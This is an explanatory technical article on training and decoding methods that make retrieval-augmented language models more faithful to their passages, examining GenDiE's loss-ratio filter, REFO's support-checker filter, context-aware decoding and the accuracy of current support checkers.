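SSFO uses every answer from memory except "I don't know" as a negative, whether or not the passage supports it. Li and colleagues' method, GenDiE (for "generate, discriminate, evolve"), adds a test that compares the probability the model assigns to a candidate negative with and without the passages. If the passages make the candidate much more likely, they probably support it, and GenDiE discards it. The test needs no human labels or second model. But a rise in probability doesn't always mean that the passages support the answer, and this matters most for the facts a model knows best.

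### Six candidates for each sentence

The training questions come from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions for which crowdworkers wrote paragraph-long answers. A search system supplies five passages per question. Li and colleagues keep the 3,414 of 4,353 questions whose passages contain at least one of the listed short answers. They split each reference answer into sentences and treat every sentence as a separate positive example.

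For each reference sentence $a$, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters receives the question $q$ and the reference sentences before $a$, written $A_{<a}$, but not the passages $P$. It then writes six candidates for the next sentence, $a' \sim p(\cdot \mid q, A_{<a})$.

Suppose the reference answer to the iPhone question gives the release date first and the announcement date second. For the second sentence, the model is given the question and the release date, and it might continue with the remark about a revolutionary device or, from memory, with January 9, 2007. The shared beginning keeps the candidates on the subject, so they tend to be closer to the positive than a whole answer from memory would be. It also reveals some of what the passages contain, which probably makes the model more likely to generate a supported continuation.

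### The loss ratio

The filter uses the loss of a text, the average negative log-probability per token. For a text $y$ of $m$ tokens and an input $x$,

$$
\mathcal{L}(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).
$$

A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ per token, a loss of 1.0 to 0.37, and a loss of 0.2 to 0.82. GenDiE keeps a candidate $a'$ only if

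$$
\frac{\mathcal{L}([A_{<a}, a] \mid q, P) - \mathcal{L}([A_{<a}, a] \mid q)}{\mathcal{L}([A_{<a}, a] \mid q)} \;<\; \frac{\mathcal{L}([A_{<a}, a'] \mid q, P) - \mathcal{L}([A_{<a}, a'] \mid q)}{\mathcal{L}([A_{<a}, a'] \mid q)},
$$

where the square brackets join the preceding sentences and the new one into a single text. Each side is the relative change in loss when the model gets the passages. The change is usually negative, because the passages usually help. A candidate therefore passes if the passages remove a smaller share of its loss than of the reference's loss. If more than two of the six pass, GenDiE keeps the two that the passages help least.

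Adding 1 to each side turns it into a ratio, the loss with the passages divided by the loss without them. *From Quantity to Quality* (2023) used the same ratio, with the user's instruction in place of the passages, to select training examples for chat models. A high ratio means the instruction did little to make the response more predictable.

Both losses are necessary. *GainRAG* (2025), a paper on choosing passages, points out that when the loss is low with a passage, the answer could come from either the passage or the model's own knowledge. The loss without the passage is used to distinguish the two cases.

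The following table applies the filter to invented numbers. In this example, the sentence is the first in its answer, so the losses don't depend on any earlier answer text.

| Sentence | Loss without passages | Loss with passages | Relative change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.0 | 1.0 | −50% | Sets the threshold |
| Unsupported remark | 1.2 | 1.1 | −8% | Kept |
| Supported statement that the model half knew | 1.2 | 0.5 | −58% | Dropped |
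| Supported fact that the model knew well | 0.20 | 0.05 | −75% | Dropped |
| Another such fact | 0.20 | 0.15 | −25% | Kept, wrongly |

The filter handles the first three candidates correctly. The last is a negative that the passages happen to support, and it passes because they could do little to raise the probability the model already gave it. This case is realistic because the loss covers every token of the sentence, including those that only affect its wording. A passage can make the date nearly certain and still leave open whether the sentence says "released" or "went on sale". If most of the 0.20 comes from such choices, the passage can't remove it. For a well-known fact, the filter's decision therefore depends largely on whether the candidate happens to use the same words as the passage.

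Dividing by the original loss helps with these facts. If Li and colleagues had compared plain differences instead, a sentence whose loss starts at 0.20 could fall by at most 0.20, which would never match the reference's fall of 1.0. The filter would then keep every supported fact of this kind.

The filter can also drop answers that the passages don't support. "The first iPhone went on sale on June 29, 2009" has no support, but the passage makes almost every word of it more likely. Its loss could easily fall from 1.2 to 0.5, and the filter would drop it. Near misses like this one, which differs from a supported sentence by one digit, are instructive negatives, but the filter favors candidates that have less to do with the passages.

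The ratio measures how much the passages raise the probability that one particular model gives a sentence. A higher ratio tends to go along with the passages supporting the sentence when the model couldn't have guessed the content without them. *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020), an early use of the comparison, gives an example. Two models learn to write biographical sentences, and only one of them sees the table of facts about the person. The model without the table gives every month about the same probability of being the birth month, while the other puts its probability on the month in the table. A word that the model without the table predicts *better* is probably not in the source. The example works because nobody can guess a stranger's birth month. With a famous person and a large language model, both predictions might be equally good, and the comparison wouldn't show whether the source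 supports the month.

The measurement also depends on how well the model uses its passages. The models that most need the training are those that mostly ignore their passages, and their loss will change little whether or not the passages support the answer.

### The preceding text in both losses

From the second sentence of an answer onward, the losses in the filter also include the preceding sentences. These sentences are the same for the reference and the candidate, but their contribution to the losses does not cancel because the filter compares ratios rather than differences.

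Suppose that the preceding text has 60 tokens and that the passages lower its loss from 2.0 to 1.6. The reference sentence and the candidates have 20 tokens each and the same losses as in the table. For the reference, the average loss over all 80 tokens falls from 2.0 to 1.45, a drop of 27.5%. For the well-known fact whose own loss fell from 0.20 to 0.05, the average falls from 1.55 to about 1.21, a drop of 21.8%. The filter now keeps this candidate, although it would drop the same sentence at the start of an answer, because nearly all of the total loss comes from the text before it. The filter also keeps the supported statement whose own loss fell from 1.2 to 0.5, since its average falls by 26.4%.

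The distortion can go the other way. If the passages lower the loss of the preceding text from 2.0 to 0.6, the reference changes by −65%, and the fact whose loss fell only from 0.20 to 0.15 changes by −68.5%. The filter drops this fact, which happens to be right, but it would also drop an unsupported sentence with the same losses. Averaging over only the new sentence's tokens would remove the problem without a downside.

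### What the ablation shows

After filtering, 11,531 of 14,841 training items remain, or 78%. An item appears to be one reference sentence with its candidates. If so, filtering removes an item only when all six candidates fail. Li and colleagues don't report the share of individual candidates that fail, which we would need to judge how often the model's memory agrees with the passages.

To test the filter, they trained the model for one round with it and one round without it, and scored the answers to the ASQA test questions. They checked support with AlignScore, a model that rates how consistent a text is with its source, and with an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained to recognize when one text implies another. The last row gives the share of the listed short answers that appear in the model's output.

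| Measure | Two random candidates | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 68.55 | 70.46 |
| T5 entailment score | 62.02 | 63.02 |
| Short answers found | 42.81% | 43.11% |

The gains are small but all in the same direction. Another table in the paper seems to list the same filtered model with identical figures except for an AlignScore of 70.18, which would make the AlignScore gain 1.6 points instead of 1.9.

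The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, however. The unfiltered model trained on two of the six candidates, picked at random, while the filtered model trained on the two with the most extreme ratios among those that passed the threshold. The conditions therefore differed in both thresholding and ranking. When at least two candidates passed, ranking all six would have selected the same two, so the threshold mattered only for sentences with one passing candidate or none. The filtered model also trained on fewer sentences, and the excluded sentences were not a random sample.

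Two more training runs would settle the question. One would use two random candidates from those that pass the threshold, and the other would use the two with the most extreme loss ratios, whether or not they pass. The current result is evidence that choosing negatives by the loss ratio helps somewhat, but not that removing accidentally supported ones does.

### The training objective

GenDiE's training objective comes from *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024), which combines ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer with a penalty on the rejected one. The method grew out of an experiment in which Hong, Lee and Thorne fine-tuned a small language model only on the preferred answers from a set of dialogues. The log-probability of the rejected answers rose along with that of the preferred ones, because ordinary fine-tuning had taught the model the general style of both.

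Let $\bar p(a)$ be the typical probability per token of sentence $a$ given the question, the passages and the preceding sentences, that is, $e$ to the power of minus its loss. The odds of the sentence are $\bar p(a)/(1-\bar p(a))$. For each pair, Li and colleagues maximize

$$
\log \bar p(a) \;+\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\bar p(a)\,/\,(1-\bar p(a))}{\bar p(a')\,/\,(1-\bar p(a'))}\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.5 .
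$$

The first term makes the positive more likely. The second term grows as the odds of the positive rise relative to the odds of the negative. The preceding sentences are only input here, so they don't distort this comparison the way they distort the filter's.

With the losses from the table, the reference has $\bar p = e^{-1.0} \approx 0.37$ and the unsupported remark has $\bar p = e^{-1.1} \approx 0.33$. Their odds are 0.58 and 0.50, a ratio of 1.17, so the second term is $0.5 \times \log\sigma(0.154) \approx -0.31$. Training can raise this term toward 0 by making the remark less likely.

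The objective makes the filter's mistakes more expensive. Differentiating the second term shows that it pushes down the negative's average log-probability with a strength of

$$
\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{1+\text{OR}} \cdot \frac{1}{1-\bar p(a')},
$$

where OR is the ratio of the odds. Leaving out $\lambda$, this is about 0.69 for the unsupported remark. The well-known supported fact that passed the filter has $\bar p = e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$, and for it the strength is about 6.6, more than nine times as much. Both factors increase with the probability of the negative, so a wrong label can weigh more than a correct one, as in DPO.

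### Later rounds

Only the first of GenDiE's three rounds uses negatives written without the passages. In the later rounds, the model writes both the positives and the negatives with the passages in its input.

The model writes three different first sentences, then three continuations of each, and so on, which produces a tree of possible answers. Li and colleagues select the finished answer that contains the most short answers from the reference. Each sentence in the selected answer becomes a positive, and an alternative that the model wrote at the same point becomes its negative, if the model scores the positive higher. The score is $\log \bar p(a)$, the average log-probability given the passages.

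One advantage of these pairs is that both sentences are in the model's own style, whereas in the first round people wrote the positives and a model wrote the negatives. Another is that the negatives are the kind of sentence the model actually produces when it has evidence.

The drawback is that the label now depends on the model's own scores. The later rounds don't subtract the loss without the passages, so *GainRAG*'s objection applies, and a sentence can score well because the model has memorized it. The procedure doesn't require the positive to be supported or the negative to be unsupported. The model trains on pairs that it already ranks in the desired order, which could reinforce its mistakes.

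Li and colleagues tested for this danger by replacing the model's score with the T5 checker's for one round. Both versions started from the same first-round model and chose from the same sampled sentences.

| Test questions | Measure | After round 1 | Round 2, own score | Round 2, T5 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | AlignScore | 70.18 | 73.05 | 73.80 |
| | T5 entailment score | 63.02 | 68.17 | 70.31 |
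| | Short answers found | 43.11% | 43.55% | 42.30% |
| ConFiQA | AlignScore | 68.82 | 71.17 | 71.73 |
| | T5 entailment score | 65.70 | 68.55 | 69.16 |
| | Correct answers | 71.70% | 73.24% | 72.69% |

ConFiQA, the second set of questions, comes from Bi and colleagues and has passages that contradict well-known facts. GenDiE never trains on it. The version with the T5 checker has an unfair advantage on the T5 score, since the same checker selected its training pairs. On AlignScore it leads by less than a point, and it gives slightly fewer correct answers. The model's own score is therefore almost as good for selecting training pairs as that of a larger, separate model. This experiment covers only the second round, and nobody seems to have run the corresponding test for the first, with a support checker in place of the loss ratio.

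### Results

The next table compares the complete method with simpler ones. "Greedy" means the model always takes the most likely next token. Beam search keeps several partial answers, here three, and continues the most likely of them.

| Training | Decoding | ASQA: AlignScore | ASQA: T5 score | ConFiQA: T5 score | ConFiQA: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers only | Greedy | 65.27 | 57.54 | 40.74 | 34.58% |
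| Reference answers only | Beam search | 73.88 | 66.47 | 62.90 | 59.68% |
| GenDiE on whole answers | Greedy | 64.48 | 56.51 | 66.17 | 77.91% |
| GenDiE, reference sentences as positives throughout | Greedy | 71.66 | 64.76 | 59.89 | 65.27% |
| GenDiE | Greedy | 73.87 | 69.16 | 70.17 | 73.72% |
| GenDiE | Beam search | 82.30 | 79.42 | 69.33 | 80.95% |
| GenDiE | Sentence search | 84.90 | 82.03 | 80.69 | 84.63% |

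The "sentence search" in the last row uses the model's score while the model is answering. It keeps three partial answers, writes three possible next sentences for each, and continues with the three best of the nine. This gives the highest scores but takes much more computation.

The decoding method matters about as much as the training. On ASQA, the plain fine-tuned model with beam search has the same AlignScore as GenDiE without it. But when both models use the same decoding method, either greedy or beam search, GenDiE's AlignScore is 8 to 9 points higher, so its training also helps.

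Much of this effect comes from the later rounds. With greedy decoding, they raise the T5 score on ASQA from 63.02 to 69.16, six times the gain measured in the filter's ablation. Keeping the reference sentences as positives throughout gives only 64.76, and on ConFiQA that variant gets worse as training continues. Li and colleagues think that new pairs from the model itself help it handle unfamiliar kinds of questions.

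Training on single sentences also matters. On ASQA, the version that ranks whole answers scores slightly below plain fine-tuning on both checkers, and its faithfulness declines from round to round. On ConFiQA, where an answer can be a single name, the same version improves. These results fit the idea that one label is too crude for a long answer of mixed quality.

Answers can also score well with a support checker because they copy the passages. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained newer models partly on the same ASQA questions, with five passages each. Sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied, so rewarding support also rewards copying. When they applied DPO to pairs ranked by a support checker, the share of words in long verbatim matches with the passages rose from 38.8% to 53.4%, and the answers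 became about a quarter shorter. Even when the two answers in each pair copied nearly equally, the share rose to 44.9%.

Li and colleagues don't measure copying, and their score favors it, because text that repeats a passage is highly predictable once the model has read the passage. Their example answer to the iPhone question ends with more than a dozen consecutive words from the passage. GenDiE finds more of the listed answers than plain fine-tuning does, so its answers have not become empty, but some of its improvement in faithfulness may come from copying more of the passages.

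### The comparison as a reward

If the passages' effect on an answer's probability is a sign of support, one can also train on it directly. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question and learns to favor those with a higher reward. For an answer $y$ and retrieved documents $D$, of which $D^+$ are labeled as relevant, they compute

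$$
\mathcal{E}(y) = \log p(y \mid q, D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log p(y \mid q, D \setminus \{d\}).
$$

$\mathcal{E}(y)$ is the fall in the answer's log-probability when its most important document is removed from the input and the others are kept. The reward is $\mathcal{E}(y)/\sqrt{T}$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, or zero if $\mathcal{E}(y)$ does not exceed a threshold, since small differences may be noise.

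Tan and colleagues chose the square root by experiment, as a compromise. $\mathcal{E}$ is a sum over tokens, so it can be larger for longer answers. Without any correction for length, the model learned to repeat itself until it reached the maximum length. When they divided by $T$, learning slowed and the length of the answers hardly changed.

The method was tested on PRGB, a benchmark that uses placeholders so that models can't rely on memory. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before answering scored 84.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. Further training raised the score to 86.7 with a reward for correct answers, 88.1 with the likelihood reward, and 89.4 with the two rewards multiplied together. Without the reasoning step, the likelihood reward and the correctness reward both gave 76.6.

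The reward has the same weakness as GenDiE's filter. If the model has memorized an answer, removing the document barely lowers the answer's probability, so even a fully supported answer gets little or no reward. The consequence is milder than in GenDiE because Tan and colleagues don't label the answer as unfaithful, but training can still favor other answers to the same question that get a higher reward.

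### Context-aware decoding

The comparison can even do without training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which makes it anew for every token while the model answers. The model runs twice, once with the passages and once without, and picks the next token from the adjusted distribution

$$
\tilde p(y_t) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid q, P, y_{<t}) \left(\frac{p(y_t \mid q, P, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}.
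$$

The fraction is greater than 1 for tokens that the passages make more likely, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. With $\alpha = 0$, the model decodes as usual. The logarithm of the fraction is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the passages. Its average over the tokens of a sentence equals the fall in loss that GenDiE's filter uses.

Shi and colleagues asked the first LLaMA model how many World Cups Argentina has won, and gave it a passage listing wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. The model still answered "Two", which had been correct when its training data ended. Suppose the probability of "Two" is 0.8 without the passage and 0.5 with it, while that of "Three" rises from 0.1 to 0.4. With $\alpha = 1$, "Two" gets a weight of $0.5^2/0.8 \approx 0.31$ and "Three" a weight of $0.4^2/0.1 = 1.6$, so "Three" is now about five times as likely as "Two".

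On NQ-Swap, the questions with exchanged names, the method raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 9.6% to 37.7%. On the unaltered questions, it raised that model's accuracy from 23.8% to 34.0%, but the accuracy of an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5 having already trained on those questions.

Their explanation involves the same weakness. If a model already knows what the passage says, the passage can't make the answer much more likely, and context-aware decoding may favor another token whose probability rose more. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, give the example of a question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The passage names Michael Gambon, and the model gives this answer with or without the passage. With context-aware decoding, it answers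 Richard Harris, the actor who died.

Invented probabilities show how this can happen. Suppose the probability of "Gambon" falls from 0.95 without the passage to 0.90 with it, while that of "Harris" rises from 0.002 to 0.05, perhaps because the passage mentions the first actor. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights are $0.90^2/0.95 \approx 0.85$ for "Gambon" and $0.05^2/0.002 = 1.25$ for "Harris", so the wrong name gets the larger weight.

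Tao and Agrawal tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions with a passage that merely restates the correct answer. Accuracy was 77.6% with ordinary decoding and 60.4% with context-aware decoding. It rose to 84.4% when they did not adjust the model's prediction wherever the model was confident and the passage hardly changed that prediction. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) had earlier limited a similar adjustment to tokens the model is uncertain about. A comparable exception might suit GenDiE's filter, because it could discard any candidate to which the model gives a high probability both with and without the passages.

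Context-aware decoding is also a strong competitor to GenDiE. When Li and colleagues applied it to their plain fine-tuned model, the model's AlignScore on ConFiQA rose from 44.94 to 77.46, above the 72.32 of GenDiE with greedy decoding. GenDiE did better on the other measures, with a T5 score of 70.17 against 52.79 and 73.7% correct answers against 49.4%. Such a large disagreement between the two support checkers, AlignScore and T5, is a reason not to rely on either alone.

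Another difficulty is that removing the passages from a prompt usually means also removing the instruction to answer from them. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested the two changes separately. One version of the prompt replaced only the passage, using one from an unrelated question, and another replaced only the instruction, telling the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. Across six models, replacing the passage alone accounted for a median of 85% of the fall in log-probability caused by removing both. Replacing the instruction had a much smaller effect, mainly where the passage contradicted the model's memory.

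Lee and colleagues then gave each comparison its own weight during decoding. Ordinary context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on altered passages but lost 2.1 on unaltered ones, where it made 7.1% of previously correct answers wrong. Their version gained 7.2 points on altered passages and 0.8 on unaltered ones, where it made 3.7% of previously correct answers wrong. GenDiE's filter could likewise give the model an unrelated passage when computing the loss "without" evidence. The two inputs would then have the same form, and the change in loss would depend more on the passages' content.

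## Filtering with a separate support checker

GenDiE's filter measures support with the model in training, which may make poor use of its passages. A support checker avoids this dependence by using a separate model to compare the candidate with the passages. The checker also makes mistakes, and the number of mislabeled negatives it misses depends on those mistakes and on how many candidates the passages supported.

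### How a checker scores a statement

Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, makes a widely used family of support checkers called HHEM. An early version joins the passage and the statement into one input, in that order, so that the network can compare each word of one with each word of the other. The network computes a number $z$, and the score is $\sigma(z)$, between 0 (no support) and 1 (full support). Vectara trained this version first to recognize when one text implies another, and then on examples that people had labeled for factual consistency.

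For instance, given the passage "A person on a horse jumps over a broken down airplane," the checker gave a score of 0.996 to the statement that a person is outdoors on a horse, and 0.0005 to the statement that a person is ordering an omelette at a diner. The order of the two texts matters, because the passage implies that a person is outdoors on a horse, but that doesn't imply the person is jumping over an airplane.

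Unsupported additions are harder to detect when they are true. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives an example in which a passage about the film *Boyhood* doesn't say who made it. The summary adds, correctly, that Richard Linklater directed the film, and also credits a co-writer. The first open version of HHEM scored this summary 0.98, and HHEM-2.1 scored it 0.26. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, only HHEM-2.1 would classify the summary as unsupported, and therefore as a suitable negative.

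### A threshold on the negative or on the gap

Let $s(P, y)$ be the checker's score for answer $y$ given passages $P$. The simplest filter keeps a pair if the negative scores below a threshold, $s(P, y^-) < \tau$. A stronger condition in some respects is a minimum gap between the two answers,

$$
s(P, y^+) - s(P, y^-) \;\ge\; \delta .
$$

The table applies both to the iPhone passage, with invented scores in parentheses, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.4$.

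| Positive | Negative | Gap | Threshold on the negative | Threshold on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On June 29, 2007 (0.98) | It had a 3.5-inch screen (0.08) | 0.90 | Kept | Kept |
| On June 29, 2007 (0.98) | It reached stores in late June 2007 (0.90) | 0.08 | Dropped | Dropped |
| It was an instant success (0.20) | It went on sale in 2008 (0.03) | 0.17 | Kept | Dropped |
| On June 29, 2007 (0.98) | On June 29, 2007, with a 3.5-inch screen (0.55) | 0.43 | Dropped | Kept |

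Filtering by the gap works better for the last two pairs. In the third, the passage doesn't support the positive either, so training on the pair would reward the model for making things up. In the fourth, the negative differs from the positive in only one unsupported detail, which makes it an especially useful example.

Requiring the positive answer to score at least 0.4 higher than the negative guarantees only that the positive scores at least 0.4 and the negative at most 0.6. If the required gap is 0.2, a negative that the evidence supports can still pass the filter because it paraphrases the evidence more loosely than the positive does and scores 0.75 to the positive's 0.95. Also requiring a minimum score for the positive would rule out the worst positives, but not this kind of negative.

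### REFO

*REFO* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a gap filter to the kind of pairs SSFO uses and trains for five rounds. Each round uses 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, each with a document.

1. The model answers each question with the document, which gives the positive, and without it, which gives the negative.
2. HHEM-2.1-Open, the freely available version of Vectara's checker, scores both answers against the document. Wang and colleagues discard the pairs whose gap is below the threshold and sort the rest from the largest gap to the smallest.
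3. The model trains on these pairs with DPO.
4. The new model and its predecessor both answer questions with the document. The new model's answer becomes the positive and its predecessor's the negative, and after another filter the model trains on these pairs too.
5. If the last step improved the model, it happens once more. The best model so far then starts the next round.

For pairs of answers written with and without the document, the threshold is 0.2 in the first round, 0.3 in the second and 0.4 in the other three. For pairs from successive models, it rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Raising the threshold makes sense if the model's positive answers improve, because larger gaps then become more common.

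One of the paper's examples asks how to put pictures from a computer on an SD card. The document says to remove the memory card from the camera, plug it into a card reader and plug the reader into a USB port. Without the document, the model answers from memory and starts with connecting the card to the computer and selecting the pictures, which is reasonable advice. In the later pair, the predecessor's answer includes the card reader from the document but then returns to selecting pictures, while the new model's answer follows the document for two steps.

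The later negatives therefore mix supported and unsupported content, as natural errors often do, but their labels are less certain. Withholding the document is a reason to expect a less faithful answer, whatever the checker's score. When two versions of a model both have the document, the checker's score is the main evidence that the older version's answer is worse, and REFO accepts the smallest score gaps for these pairs.

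A variant called Att-REFO also changes the DPO loss. It multiplies the difference inside the loss by a factor that is larger when the model attended more to the document than to its own earlier words while writing the positive answer.

### Results and ablation

The starting scores on the following tests are the same as in the SSFO paper, which makes the two methods easy to compare.

| Model | Test | Before training | SSFO | REFO | Att-REFO |
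|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap | 73.5% | 81.2% | 90.1% | 88.2% |
| | MemoTrap | 73.6% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 79.3% |
| | SQuAD | 88.2% | 89.0% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NQ-Swap | 79.4% | 84.2% | 84.8% | 87.6% |
| | MemoTrap | 54.2% | 57.7% | 58.7% | 57.8% |
| | SQuAD | 90.3% | 92.0% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| Mistral-7B | NQ-Swap | 67.8% | 86.7% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| | MemoTrap | 34.3% | 37.2% | 54.8% | 42.7% |
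| | SQuAD | 84.8% | 89.0% | 95.3% | 93.9% |

REFO beats SSFO in every row, by 0.6 to 17.6 points. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the filter, because REFO also uses about five times as many questions and adds the pairs from successive models. On the part of ConFiQA where a passage contradicts several known facts at once, REFO raises Llama's accuracy from 33.7% to 74.0% and Mistral's from 27.8% to 69.8%. Qwen's rises only from 40.2% to 43.2%, which is below the 47.0% it reaches with Context-DPO.

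These scores come from matching answers to references, so they don't depend on HHEM. But like the SSFO tests, they don't penalize unsupported remarks that accompany a correct answer, so they can't show whether the checker reduced those remarks, the problem it should help with most.

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of REFO with parts removed. Without the pairs from successive models, Llama and Mistral improved more slowly and leveled off at lower scores. When the researchers removed the checker, they had to remove those pairs too, since they could no longer tell which of the two answers was better. With the checker, Llama and Qwen improved faster and more steadily. Because the full method and the version without a checker differ in two ways, the gap between them doesn't measure the filter's effect alone. Comparing the two reduced versions would be more informative, since both train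 only on answers written with and without the document, and only one filters and sorts the pairs.

The checker worked poorly with Mistral. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original Mistral model wrote worse answers, so the thresholds were too high and left too little training data. This is plausible for a gap filter, which drops any pair whose positive answer scores low, however bad the negative answer is. A weak model may lose most of its pairs. Keeping a fixed share of the pairs, those with the largest gaps, would prevent this but let in more doubtful pairs.

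### How many wrong labels remain

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers without the passages, and the passages happen to support 300 of them. A checker that keeps 90% of the 700 unsupported answers and 15% of the 300 supported ones leaves 630 + 45 = 675. Of these, 45 are mislabeled, which is 6.7% instead of the original 30%. In general, the mislabeled share after filtering is

$$
\frac{a f}{a f + (1-a)\,k},
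$$

where $a$ is the share of candidates that the passages support, $f$ is the share of those that the filter wrongly keeps, and $k$ is the share of unsupported candidates that it keeps.

A stricter threshold lowers both $f$ and $k$. The rates in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Filter | Unsupported answers kept | Supported answers kept | Mislabeled share |
|---|---|---|---|
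| None | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Lenient | 630 (90%) | 45 (15%) | 6.7% |
| Stricter | 490 (70%) | 15 (5%) | 3.0% |
| Very strict | 280 (40%) | 6 (2%) | 2.1% |

Going from the lenient filter to the stricter one removes 30 mislabeled negatives but also discards 140 good ones, or about five good negatives for each mislabeled one. Tightening the filter another step discards 23 good negatives for each mislabeled one. If there are plenty of questions, one can generate more negatives to replace those lost. The replacements will differ, though, because a strict threshold mainly removes answers that are partly supported or close to the passages' wording, and these are often the most instructive.

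The result also depends heavily on $a$. On Natural Questions, only 31% of GPT-3.5's answers from memory conflicted with the passage. Out of 1,000 such answers, the lenient filter would keep 279 good negatives and about 104 mislabeled ones, so 27% of the remaining labels would still be wrong. So a checker that filters negatives quite well for company documents can fail on questions about common knowledge.

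### The accuracy of current checkers

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) combined three models into one system and tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims, drawn from 11 datasets, that people have labeled as supported or unsupported. Checkers are usually scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so guessing gives 50%. The system reached 79.5%, level with the best published result in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they released its prediction for every claim, so others can check the score. In *HalluGuard* (2025), Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues trained a much smaller checker, with 4 billion parameters, which reached 75.7%.

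Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of error equal weight, but they affect a filter differently. When the checker rejects a supported answer, a mislabeled negative stays in the training data, whereas accepting an unsupported answer only loses a good negative. The table applies the measured error rates to the 1,000 answers above, 300 of which have support. RAGTruth is the part of the benchmark with text that models wrote from supplied passages.

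| Checker | Claims | Unsupported claims rejected | Supported claims rejected | Negatives left | Mislabeled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Average of 11 datasets | 77.2% | 18.1% | 595 | 9.1% |
| One of its models alone | Average of 11 datasets | 66.6% | 10.9% | 499 | 6.6% |
| GauntletScore | RAGTruth | 90.8% | 15.1% | 681 | 6.7% |
| HalluGuard | RAGTruth | 77.7% | 9.3% | 572 | 4.9% |

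The single model is less accurate than the full system but gives cleaner negatives, because it rejects fewer supported claims. The benchmark ranking can therefore be a misleading guide for choosing a filter.

REFO's checker, HHEM-2.1-Open, is considerably weaker. PromptLayer's model directory lists its balanced accuracy on RAGTruth as 74.3% for question answering and 64.4% for summaries. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares it with a newer version that Vectara sells. In these tests, the open version recognized at most 37.7% of the unsupported RAGTruth summaries, whether the source texts were short or long, and the median unsupported summary scored at least 0.643. Scores can't exceed 1, so a negative with that score can't be 0.4 below its positive, and REFO's later rounds would always discard it. Answers written without a document should be easier to recognize as unsupported than flawed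 summaries of one, but the figures still fit the suggestion that the filter left Mistral with too little data.

### Paraphrases, inferences and long answers

Checkers often reject fair paraphrases. On WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims and their cited sources, GauntletScore accepted 71% of the supported claims, while one of its models alone accepted 88%. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents review 30 of the errors on this dataset. Where the system itself was wrong, it had mostly rejected a reasonable paraphrase or a claim with a trivial detail missing from the source. A filter with this fault wrongly keeps "It reached stores in late June 2007" as a negative for the iPhone question.

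A checker can also accept an unsupported answer. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that a checker with a billion parameters sometimes inferred support from shared words. Such a checker would tend to accept "June 29, 2009" because the rest of the sentence matches the passage, so the filter would discard a good negative. GenDiE's loss ratio has a similar weakness.

The same checker also failed to combine information from several sentences. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues measured this weakness in MiniCheck, a checker with 7 billion parameters. It scored 82.0 out of 100 on claims from LLM-AggreFact but 59.3 on CoverBench, whose claims require more complex reasoning. Both scores are macro F1, which penalizes wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Training another small checker on additional artificial examples that require several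 steps of inference raised its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0. When filtering negatives written from memory, a checker that considers a passage's two dates separately may label "Apple released the phone less than six months after announcing it" unsupported, even though the dates together support it.

A checker can miss a single wrong detail in a long answer. One dataset in LLM-AggreFact contains multi-sentence summaries of full news articles. Two of GauntletScore's models, judging each summary as a whole, caught 37% and 33% of the unsupported ones. The full system, which splits a claim into parts, caught 58%. These figures are rough because the dataset has only 57 unsupported summaries, but they are a reason to score an answer sentence by sentence. One could also use the scores to find the unsupported sentence and make it alone the negative.

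Some of a checker's apparent errors are errors in the benchmark. Seo and colleagues selected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous cases, about 16% in total. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases raised the scores of nine models by 8 to 13 points. This increase is probably an overestimate, because people reviewed only examples where at least one model disagreed with the label, so any wrong label that all the models agreed with would have stayed.

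### Evaluating with the same checker

If the same checker filters the training pairs and grades the trained model, its mistakes can inflate the grades. For example, if it accepts any sentence that shares enough words with the passage, training favors such sentences, and the grades rise whether or not the passage supports them. This may have happened to a mild degree in GenDiE's second round, in the version where the T5 checker both chose the pairs and graded the answers.

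In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini both to label the training answers and to grade the trained models. On held-out questions from the same collection, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that GPT-4o-mini marked as hallucinated fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, that share rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

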